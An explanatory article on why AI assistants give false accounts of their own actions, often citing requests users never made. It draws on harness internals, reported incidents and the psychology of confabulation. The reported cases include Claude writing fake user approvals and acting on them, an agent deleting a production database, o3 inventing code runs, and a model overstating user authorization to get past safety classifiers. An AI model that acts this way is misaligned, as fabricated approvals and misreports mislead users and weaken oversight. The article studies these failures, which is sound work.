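# When chatbots explain themselves by citing things the user never said

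## What does an assistant have to go on when asked why it did something?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People now give chatbots tasks as well as questions, and when a result looks odd, they ask the chatbot why. It nearly always gives a reason. Sometimes it says the user requested, mentioned or approved the odd part, though nothing like that appears in the conversation.

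Suppose a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and types "Please cut this to one page." The assistant cuts it to one page and removes the paragraph about a two-year career break. When the applicant asks why it removed that paragraph, the assistant replies, "You asked me to leave out the career break." But the applicant's only earlier request was about length.

That reply is a self-explanation, which is what a model says when someone asks why it gave an earlier answer or took an earlier action. A faithful explanation names what caused the answer, whether or not it sounds plausible. If the model dropped the paragraph because the cover letters in its training data seldom mention career breaks, then "letters like this usually leave breaks out" would be faithful, and "I needed the space" would be false even though it sounds better. The assistant's reply to the applicant looks like a confabulation,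 a false account that the speaker gives fluently and without evident intent to deceive, and that fills a gap in what the speaker knows.

### How a chat reaches the model

A model doesn't retain the conversation between messages, so each time the user sends something, software assembles a text and the model processes it from the beginning. This text, called the context, is everything the model receives when it writes its next words. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that in an ordinary chat, the input at each turn is the whole previous history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of later inputs. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation on its servers and send only an identifier for it, but the model still receives the old text, and OpenAI bills for it as input every time.

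The software that does the assembling is the harness. It also runs the model's tools and passes messages between model and user. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, took one apart in public: the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user opens a session and types a first request, the model receives roughly this, in order:

1. A system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls.
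2. Definitions of the tools that the model may call, such as a command shell or web search.
3. Instructions that the harness supplies for the particular model.
4. A message about permissions: which folders the model may write to, and when it should ask the user before running a command.
5. Optional further instructions, some from the user's configuration file and some that Codex gathers from several other sources.
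6. A short message giving the current folder and the type of shell.
7. The request.

The user typed the last item. The model then either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the context and sends everything back to the model. One request from the user can set off hundreds of these calls, so the user's own words may be a tiny part of the record by the time anyone asks about the work.

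The model identifies who wrote each passage from role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. (Codex also has a "developer" label, which ranks between system and user.) These tags are themselves part of the text. A commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the raw format for Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model. Each turn has an opening marker, the word "system", "user" or "assistant", the message, and a closing marker. The commenter pointed out that without the markers, the model would have a run of sentences and nothing to indicate that they were a conversation. OpenAI's published format for its own open-weight models is similar but adds channels, which separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from the reply meant for the user.

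The "user" label covers more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, tool results arrive inside user messages in the company's programming interface. Codex puts the "user" label on its note about the current folder, and Bolin explains that if the folder changes mid-session, the harness adds a new note under the same label. A model that treats everything labelled "user" as the user's own words will sometimes be wrong, partly because of the labelling.

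Much of this material never appears on the user's screen. A hidden insertion is text that the provider or harness adds to the context and the user does not see. The most familiar example is the system prompt, which in Claude's apps supplies the date and a long list of behavioural instructions at the start of every conversation. In the prompts it published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic also warned the models that they might forget their instructions in a long conversation, and that it might therefore add a set of reminders, between special tags, to the end of the person's message. A "user" message with these reminders contains text that the person did not write and does not know about.

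The published prompts don't cover everything either. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison went looking for a passage that was missing from Anthropic's published prompt and asked Claude about it. Claude replied that other blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, such as memory notes, tools for searching past chats, and rules for web search and citation. This list is Claude's own account of its context, so it needs the same caution as any other self-explanation, though a model is more likely to describe text in its context accurately than its own motives. If the list is right, it complicates the applicant's case, because with memory on, "you asked me to" could refer to something the applicant really did ask for weeks ago in another chat.

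Every model has a limit on how much context it can take, so when a long session nears a set threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary that replaced the conversation. Codex now uses a service that returns a shortened list of items, one of them encrypted. With either method, the user's exact words can disappear from the context while remaining on the user's screen.

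### "Why did you do that?" starts a new piece of writing

The harness adds the applicant's question to the end of the context, as it would any other message, and the model writes a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each token depending on everything before it. In symbols, the model first drew the shortened letter from P(letter | context), and it now draws the explanation from P(explanation | context, letter, question). At no step does the model go back and inspect the run that produced the letter. The context contains the finished letter, but it includes the reason for the missing paragraph only if somebody wrote that reason down.

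An assistant may have slightly more to go on than the text of the conversation. The network computes internal activations for all the text in its context, including its own earlier replies, and providers store some of these and reuse them across requests to save money. Whether a model can use any of these activations to report what went on inside it is an empirical question.

An assistant's earlier replies also count as evidence, whether or not they are true. Bolin gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as a typical message at the end of a Codex turn. Even if the user never asked for that file, the sentence goes into the history. When the user later asks why the file exists, the model has its own earlier statement that the user requested it.

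### Whether the earlier reasoning is still there

Most current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. If the applicant's assistant wrote there that the career break might put employers off, the text records what may be the true reason. But the chain of thought may be gone by the time the applicant asks.

Until recently, systems usually removed a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which the visible messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, deletes the reasoning that led up to earlier final answers when it serves models in OpenAI's open format, because those models are designed to have it removed. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion found that Nvidia's Nemotron also removes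 earlier reasoning by default, but has a setting to turn this off.

The two largest American developers have since moved towards keeping reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic keeps it by default for its Fable and Mythos models, Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later, and Claude Haiku 5.5. For older Opus and Sonnet models, and every Haiku up to 4.5, it removes earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, unless that message is a tool result. According to OpenAI's current guide, the GPT-5.6 family gets reasoning from earlier turns by default, and older models do not. Developers can change the setting on models that support both modes, and each response includes the mode that was used.

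Even a model that keeps its reasoning by default can lose it. Switching to another model mid-conversation often drops it, and editing the history can too. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface removes reasoning if anyone has inserted or rewritten text ahead of it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A request with such edits fails unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning, in which case the model answers without it. Anthropic lists compaction and injected reminders among the practices likely to trigger this check. On simple requests, a model may write no chain of thought at all.

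A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed what can happen when an agent loses its earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the change cleared it again on every later turn. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude kept working, increasingly "without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing", until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic does not mention false explanations among the complaints, so the episode shows that a model can lose the record of its reasons, but is only indirect evidence of how models explain themselves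 without one.

A user can hardly find out which situation applies by asking the model. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion asked Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, whether it could see its reasoning from earlier turns. Its first answer was uncertain, and after some pushback it answered that it could not. The contributor took this as a hint that Claude Code discards reasoning, but acknowledged that the model might just have been agreeing. Agreement seems at least as likely, since Anthropic describes keeping the reasoning as Claude Code's normal behaviour.

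Outsiders cannot read the reasoning directly either. Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold the raw text and offer at most a summary, which in Anthropic's case a different model writes. The reasoning itself is sent encrypted, so it may be in the context but unreadable in the transcript. On several current Claude models, a request to set out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused.

### Four ways for the answer to be wrong

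An assistant's account of the missing paragraph can fail in four different ways, and they call for different checks.

| Error | What happened | What the assistant answers | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented content | The applicant asked for one page, and nothing in the context mentions leaving out career breaks. | "You asked me to leave out the career break." | A search of the context |
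| Source misattribution | A web page that the assistant fetched advises applicants to leave out career breaks. | "You told me to leave out career breaks." | A search of the context, with an eye to who wrote the passage |
| Wrong cause | The applicant did ask for one page, but the assistant would have dropped the paragraph anyway. | "I cut it to get the letter down to one page." | A rerun without the page limit |
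| Denial | The system prompt of a careers website tells the assistant to remove career breaks. | "I had no instructions about career breaks." | A search of the context |

Anyone with the complete log can check for invention, misattribution and denial without knowing how the model works, because all three are claims about what the log contains. They differ in what they imply about the cause. A request that appears nowhere in the context cannot have prompted the cut, so an explanation that relies on an invented request is also unfaithful. A misattributed explanation may be partly right, since the advice on the web page may well have led the assistant to drop the paragraph even though the assistant names the wrong source. Sometimes the real source is the assistant itself, as when users of Claude Code report that the model wrote a line beginning "Human:" and then obeyed it. A denial is false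 if the instruction is in the log, even if the instruction didn't affect the letter.

Checking the log can't catch an explanation that cites something the user did say but that wasn't the cause. An applicant who reads "I cut it to get the letter down to one page" can scroll up and find their request for one page, but the log doesn't show whether that request led to the cut. Only a counterfactual test, which removes the request and runs the model again (several times, since its output varies), can show that the assistant would have cut the paragraph anyway.

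"The log" has to mean the full context, which includes much more than the applicant can scroll through. Suppose the provider had added a reminder to the end of the applicant's message, telling the assistant to keep career breaks out of cover letters. If the assistant then said "you asked me to", the applicant would think it had invented the request. The full context would show that it had attributed the provider's instruction to the applicant, an easy mistake to make because the reminder sits under the label "user". Compaction can cause the opposite error. If a request has been dropped from the context, the assistant may deny ever receiving it, which is right about the context it now has but wrong about the conversation. To establish that a reason has no source, someone has to search the system prompt, the memory notes, the tool results, any summaries and the encrypted reasoning as well as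 the chat. For most commercial chatbots, only the provider can do that.

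## What do the recorded cases show?

Most published cases come from people who use coding agents. Users notice when an agent acts on a request that nobody made, and they can check the session log. In the clearest cases, unlike in the cover letter example, the request that the assistant cites is in the log, but the assistant wrote it.

### Requests the assistant wrote itself

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two sessions from late January 2026. In one, Dwyer asked Claude Code to run a local preview of a draft article and list its five worst typos or errors. It listed five, then, with no new message from Dwyer, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the errors still in it. Dwyer had turned off the prompts that ask a user to approve risky actions, so it could publish without asking.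 When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, its reply began "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and published again.

This is source misattribution, one of the four kinds of error, because the message exists but Claude credits it to the wrong speaker. Its answer may be partly right about the cause, since the deployment did follow that message. But the answer leaves out that Claude had made up the message as if it came from the user. When Dwyer later asked, Claude mistook its own text for Dwyer's.

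In the other session, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to rerun it for the missing routes. It then wrote Dwyer's reply itself, saying that the results were enough, pointing out a good price from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, and adding "I'll check Skyscanner manually" for the rest. Dwyer doesn't report asking Claude who had said this, so the session has an invented user message but no false self-explanation.

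Three months later, Dwyer (2026) collected two more examples in *Claude mixes up who said what*. One is a screenshot from Reddit in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. An H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip for AI work, and tearing it down presumably meant deleting the server containing it. This looks like the same misattribution, though the evidence is thinner. The word "too" suggests that the session had already shut something else down, perhaps because the user asked. If so, Claude may have extended a real instruction to cover the H100.

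The other example has a full transcript, which a programmer called nathell shared after reading Dwyer's article. Claude was translating a program from one language to another and asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning save the changes to the project's history. After several background commands finished, Claude answered its own question in nathell's name, with some praise for the work so far, and treated the answer as approval.

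*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* includes a contributor's report of an almost identical case from late March, with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude asked whether to commit its work and update its file of standing instructions. After a notice that a background agent had finished an experiment, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit", added an instruction about which opponent its experiments should use by default, and started reading a file. The user interrupted to say they hadn't written that. Claude replied that the message had "appeared as if it came from you but wasn't yours" and that it would disregard it.

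Two users challenged Claude about messages it had written, and it gave opposite answers. It blamed Dwyer, who had asked a question, but agreed with the LessWrong contributor, who had made a statement. The second answer was correct, but the contributor had just supplied it, so it is poor evidence that Claude recognised its own writing. Only a controlled test could distinguish recognition from agreement with the user.

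The LessWrong discussion began with sessions in which no user was present. Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop, and between checks it sometimes wrote a message starting with "Human:" and acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. The posters had seen this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If someone had later asked Claude why the monitoring had changed, it could have answered "you told me to", and a quick look at the log would have seemed to confirm it.

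One commenter worried that a model could use such messages to get around its instructions. If the invented user says it may skip a test, the model can skip it without disobeying. The published cases give this worry only weak support. In both commit sessions the invented message approved what Claude had just proposed, and in the flight session it excused Claude from more work. But users often type such things at that point, so a model that was only predicting the user's next message would write them too.

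*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (RYSH233, 2026) describes a similar case from May 2026 in Cursor, another company's code editor, which was running Opus 4.7. The agent offered several options for what to do next. A block of text then appeared containing the Chinese for "I choose B", along with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around real user messages. RYSH233 had sent nothing, but the agent acted as if the user had chosen option B. Several costly requests ran within minutes and used up part of RYSH233's monthly allowance.

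### Text from searches and from the provider

Assistants also misattribute sources by crediting users with text that came from elsewhere. A user of the search company Kagi's assistant, which was running Claude 3.7, complained that after the assistant searched the web, it insisted in later replies that the user was "showing" it the results. It seemed to the user that Claude thought they were uploading the same files again with every message. The model could easily make this mistake if the harness attached the results to the user's messages, but the complaint doesn't include the raw context needed to confirm this.

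Reminders from the provider are harder to classify because the user can't see them. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, usize (2026) tried to find one by sending Claude "How are you?" spelled backwards, hoping the odd text would trigger an automatic safeguard. Claude's displayed reasoning included the remark "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically", but in its next reply Claude denied that there was any such thing. A second session went the same way. When usize showed Claude a screenshot of its reasoning, Claude conceded the point and talked about its system prompt, but then suggested that the reminder had been a hallucination. In later reasoning, Claude mentioned that the reminder included an instruction not to make users aware of it.

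If the reminder was real and still in the context, Claude's reply was a denial, and the log shows it was false. The harness may instead have added the reminder for a single turn and then removed it, as usize suspected, in which case Claude was right about the context it had when it answered. Or there was never a reminder, and Claude invented it in its reasoning. Anthropic has said publicly that it may add reminders to users' messages, which makes a real one plausible, and Claude mentioned this one before usize asked about it. However, usize kept returning to the same idea in the same words, and acknowledged that this can lead a model to invent consistent details. To check, usize tried asking about a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist. If Claude had described that too, its earlier descriptions would have been little evidence that the first reminder was real. But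 by then the service was switching usize's requests to an older model, so the check never took place.

### Events that never happened

In other cases, the assistant's explanation cites an event that does not appear in the log, often something the assistant says it did itself. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, analyses how people respond to obvious errors by ChatGPT, using real conversations from the public WildChat collection. One user wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop and got one wrong link after another. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal calls this performative accountability, meaning that the user treats the chatbot as something that can answer for its conduct, and the chatbot produces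 text in the form of such an answer, with no memory of why it wrote the earlier reply.

OpenAI's o3 invented much more elaborate explanations. Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, tested a pre-release version of the model and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. The version had no tool for running code, but it often told testers that it had run some, and in one conversation it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When testers pointed out that a result was wrong, it defended its story with further details, such as saying it had miscopied the number. Like ChatGPT's remark about the link, these details were invented, but o3 attributed the mistake to its own imaginary actions and not to the user. Transluce suggested that this might happen partly because o3 could not see the reasoning behind its earlier answers when a tester asked about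 them.

In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, the blogger therealjhuber describes how Claude also reported that someone had planted an instruction in a file it was working on. The blogger made a decision based on that report. Claude later searched the two relevant files, found no match and admitted that it had invented the instruction. The search showed that the instruction was not in those files, but it could not rule out the rest of the context. When Claude was then told to write a handover document with no hallucinations, it included output from a command that had never returned it.

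Assistants don't always make excuses. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes an agent running on Claude that deleted a live database, along with its backups, belonging to a company called PocketOS. When Crane, of PocketOS, asked why, the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and acknowledged that Crane had never asked for the deletion. Anyone with the log could check that it was right about the request. It is less clear that guessing was the cause, since the agent could have inferred that from the log afterward, as Crane could.

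Anthropic could make a better check after one of its models attacked real computer systems during what the model treated as a sanctioned exercise. According to SecurityWeek, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise, and 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. When asked afterwards, the model consistently answered that it had believed the test covered its actions. This explanation agrees with the reasoning the model wrote at the time, and comparing the two is a stronger test than judging whether the explanation is plausible. Users of commercial models can't make this comparison because they don't get the raw reasoning.

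In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught rare cases of it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". As in the cover letter reply, the user was credited with more than they had said. But Claude's overstatement helped it get past a check, while the applicant's assistant was answering a question about something already done. Anthropic's summary doesn't include the messages, so readers can't tell whether Claude stretched a real permission or invented one.

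### Is the harness or the model at fault?

When Claude writes a user's message and then attributes it to the user, the error could arise in the model or in the software around it, called the harness. In the April article, Dwyer blamed the harness. On this account, Claude Code was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so confident that Dwyer had written them. Dwyer had also seen the problem several times in one day and then not again for months, which suggests a faulty release more than a permanent weakness in the model. Readers objected that the same problem had been reported with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added an update acknowledging the doubt and noting that the problem seems to appear as a conversation nears the context limit. That pattern fits either explanation, because a very long context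 may confuse the model and also leads the harness to start compacting the history.

The wording of the messages is evidence against Dwyer's theory. "Please deploy" and "That's enough, thanks!" sound like something a user would type, and a model has little reason to write thanks when reasoning about its task. Another small clue is in the commit transcript on LessWrong, where Claude Code printed "Yes, please commit" with the bullet it puts before Claude's replies, not the symbol it puts before the user's typing. At least the part of the harness that draws the screen attributed the message to the right speaker.

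Other harnesses have had trouble with the same models. Bolt, a service for building apps with AI, found that Opus 4.7 occasionally produced what looked like system messages, such as comments on whether ordinary code was malicious. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports experiments in which models judged who was speaking more by how a text sounded than by its role tag, which is a reason to expect models to confuse speakers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", which may include files and tool results as well as user messages.

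But harnesses do produce false user input. According to Anthropic's release notes, a June 2026 release of Claude Code fixed a bug that had made it treat scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other software as keyboard input. Before the fix, one of these messages could approve an action that was waiting for the user's permission. If the user had then asked Claude why it went ahead, "you approved it" would have matched what the harness recorded.

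The interface can also record an answer that the user didn't mean to give. In July 2026 Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, apologised for a change to the tool that Claude uses to ask users multiple-choice questions. The change was meant to help with unanswered questions, which had been holding up long jobs. In the same discussion, one user complained that Claude Code had accepted an answer before they had read the question. Others found that when they clicked on the window only to bring it to the front, Claude Code counted the click as a choice.

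The Cursor case involved both. Staff told RYSH233 that, even when a response was complete, the editor had been adding a line to the conversation saying that the response had been interrupted and that the model should continue. The model was also repeating the tags from its prompt in its output, where they could look like a real user message. Together the two faults produced the loop of costly requests. Cursor later reported that the false interruption notices had become much less common, but it was still tracking the fake user messages.

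Claude Code's use of the "user" label may also contribute to such cases. The analysis *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted 17,305 entries with that label in the logs of 88 Claude Code threads. A person had plausibly typed only 13.3% of them, and nearly all the rest were tool results. This labeling is a design choice, not a fault, though Codex kept tool results separate in the same dataset.

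These findings suggest an explanation for the two commit sessions. Claude asks a question, and before the user replies, a notice arrives that a background task has finished. If the harness gives the notice the "user" label, Claude's question is followed by a user turn with no answer in it, and Claude writes the answer that would normally be there.

Anthropic's fix fits this explanation. On July 9, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which notices about background tasks include an explicit statement that no human input has occurred. According to the release notes, this is meant to prevent Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The change is to the harness, but it can only work if the model takes the notice into account. The word "fabricated" suggests that Anthropic had found invented approvals rather than mislabeled reasoning. The one-sentence note doesn't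 explain how the approvals arose.

It is still the closest thing to an official account of the cause. Anthropic's long April 2026 report on Claude Code's quality problems doesn't mention user messages that Claude wrote itself. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in March and April can't explain all the cases. The commit session on LessWrong happened at about the right time, but Dwyer's two sessions came two months too early. Anthropic notes that the bug affected only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which rules it out for the cases with Opus 4.7.

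The exact text that passed between harness and model, with every role tag in place, would settle most individual cases.

| What the raw record contains | Main fault | Is "that was your message" right about the context? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model wrote the line as plain text in its own turn | Model | No |
| The model wrote the line in its own turn, and the harness stored it under "user" | Harness | Yes |
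| The model produced the marker that opens a user's turn and went on writing | Model, and the software that should have stopped it there | Yes |
| The harness or interface produced the line | Harness | Yes |

In the last three rows, a model that relies on its role tags would confidently blame the user. To test for a shared cause, someone with the log of a commit session could replay it many times from the moment before the invented reply, with the notice about the background task in place, removed, or given a different label. If removing the notice stopped the invented approvals, the notice would be part of the cause. Running other models on the same log would show how much the behavior depends on the model.

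### How often does it happen?

None of these accounts shows how often chatbots cite things the user never said. People posted them because they noticed something strange, and Dwyer suspects that people notice only when Claude "gives itself permission to do something bad". Users would probably miss an invented approval for something they wanted anyway. Erdal's conversations can't provide a rate either, because Erdal searched a collection of about a million for users complaining and chatbots apologising repeatedly, and kept 24.

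The records are also incomplete. The H100 report is a screenshot that doesn't include what the user had said earlier. Nathell's full transcript is more complete, but it may still leave out parts of the context that the user can't see. These gaps matter most for claims that a chatbot entirely invented what it cited, and less for the self-written approvals, where the user can see the line on the screen and knows they didn't type it.

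Claude also accounts for most of the list, and most of its cases involve coding agents. This may be because Claude has a weakness, or because many programmers leave Claude Code running unattended and write about it afterwards. To tell which, someone would have to count invented user messages per thousand sessions across several models and harnesses, and only the companies that run them have the logs. Anthropic describes the cases its monitoring caught in Mythos 5.1 as "rare" but gives no figure.

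## How do people explain their own behaviour when they do not know its cause?

Psychologists can study false explanations more rigorously than chatbot users can, because in an experiment they control the real cause of people's behaviour and can compare it with the reasons people give. The best-known of these experiments involved stockings.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers in a shop pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers wait to choose until they have looked at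 everything, which would favour whatever they see last.

### Reasons that an outsider could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, rather than by remembering how they made it. They base these judgments on theories they share with the people around them. For example, a stocking's knit or weave seems like a plausible reason for liking it, but its position on a table doesn't. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping when a traffic light changes, while others are vague associations between a cause and an effect. Many of the theories are true, so many explanations are also correct, as when someone says they dislike a stranger for hitting them.

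If this is correct, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's behaviour about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long job application for a counselling post. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. A second group guessed the effects from one-line descriptions, without seeing the application. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

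| Rating | Readers' estimates against outsiders' guesses | Readers' estimates against the true effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about their intelligence ratings, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, neither group did much better than chance. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that to show they are aware of what influenced them, people must explain it more accurately than an observer could guess from a general description of the situation.

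People can also overlook a cause they remember. In another of the 1977 experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

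People sometimes explain their behaviour by citing the wrong event from memory. In 1931 the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be no help. Everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the other had helped.

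Most of the reasons people give in this research refer to the thing chosen or to the person choosing. One is closer to a chatbot's "you asked me to". Zimbardo and colleagues gave people electric shocks during a learning task, and some of them learned faster the second time. When the researchers pointed this out and asked why, a typical reply was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down." Like the chatbot's explanation, this reply refers to something the other person supposedly did, but it is openly a guess. Nisbett and Wilson also based their report of it on Zimbardo's recollection, not on a count of answers.

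### Objections to the 1977 experiments

Nisbett and Wilson told readers that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a person who named another factor may have named a more important one.

In *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests, misdefined causality and made an argument that no evidence could refute. The last objection has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson treat even a correct explanation as a shared theory that happened to fit. The comparison with outsiders partly answers it, because if people consistently explained their own behaviour better than outsiders did, that would be evidence against the theory. Smith and Miller also suspected that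 the argument served to protect existing theories about how people assign causes. In several experiments, people's behaviour had changed as those theories predicted, but their descriptions of their own thinking had not.

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what the researcher asks and when. People who think aloud during a task can accurately report what they are attending to. A later "why" question is often about something they never attended to, so they have to infer the answer. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that interrupting people in the middle of a decision might produce better reports than the questions they tested, which came seconds or minutes after the event.

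*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection should be judged by how well people report the process of deciding, whereas the stocking study tested whether they knew what had caused their decision. A shopper might correctly describe comparing the pairs and choosing one without knowing that position had affected the choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much when someone asks an AI system why it deleted a file, because they usually want to know the cause.

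### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

The stocking study also can't show which shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair, because some who took the right-most pair would have taken it wherever it lay. To identify one person's explanation as false, a researcher needs to know what caused that person's behaviour.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues studied this question in split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. The researchers could show a word to only the right half, then ask the patient to explain what they did next. In a well-known example, the word was an instruction to walk. The patient got up, and when the researcher asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which produced this answer, had not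 received the instruction.

Peters reports that the philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks such cases undermine the intuition that healthy people introspect their intentions, since the patient could not tell that he had made his up. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) presents Carruthers's theory that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, but with extra evidence such as their own inner speech and mental images. A few patients with divided brains can't establish that this is true of everyone else. Their mistake is also the opposite of the assistant's in the cover letter example. The patient followed an instruction and gave his own intention as the reason, while the assistant acted without an instruction and claimed to have been given one.

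People without brain damage can also fail to notice that their choice has been swapped, and then give reasons for choosing the other option. This is called choice blindness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

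People detected 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, when the researchers counted any sign of detection at the time, including a vague remark that something had gone wrong. After the session, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. They let anyone who then claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped photographs, and counted a correct pick even if the person also picked genuine ones. Including these later detections, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The figure was lower when the researchers left out trials after a person's first detection, since someone who has caught one swap will watch for the next.

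The researchers expected that they would have found more detections if they had asked people on every trial whether a swap had occurred. They had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too polite to mention it. Among people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a swap.

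Independent raters compared the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some people cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held. Many answers, such as that she had a nice face, fitted both photographs. The same researchers later found the effect with tastes and smells. According to Hall (2010), people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple was replaced with bitter grapefruit. In 2026 other researchers adapted the method to people who rate chatbot answers and to language models.

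Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, saw choice blindness as a way to restart research that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had failed to inspire. But choice blindness doesn't show that people can never recover how they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided people through a detailed description of how they had decided. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have given them access to the decision, as Petitmengin and colleagues believe, or it may mainly have fixed the chosen face in their memory. Either way, careful questioning worked far better than simply asking why. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, concede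 that one person's report may be flawed if a researcher reads it as a complete and objective account of what went on in that person's mind.

### Who said it?

None of these experiments tested whether people remember who said what. Memory researchers study that under the name source monitoring, and their work is closer to the cases where Claude wrote a line and attributed it to the user.

The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as people deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about it, or telling a joke to the person they heard it from. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what people were told or shown from what they produced themselves. Johnson and Raye published a theory of it in 1981, and Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the approach to other sources in 1993.

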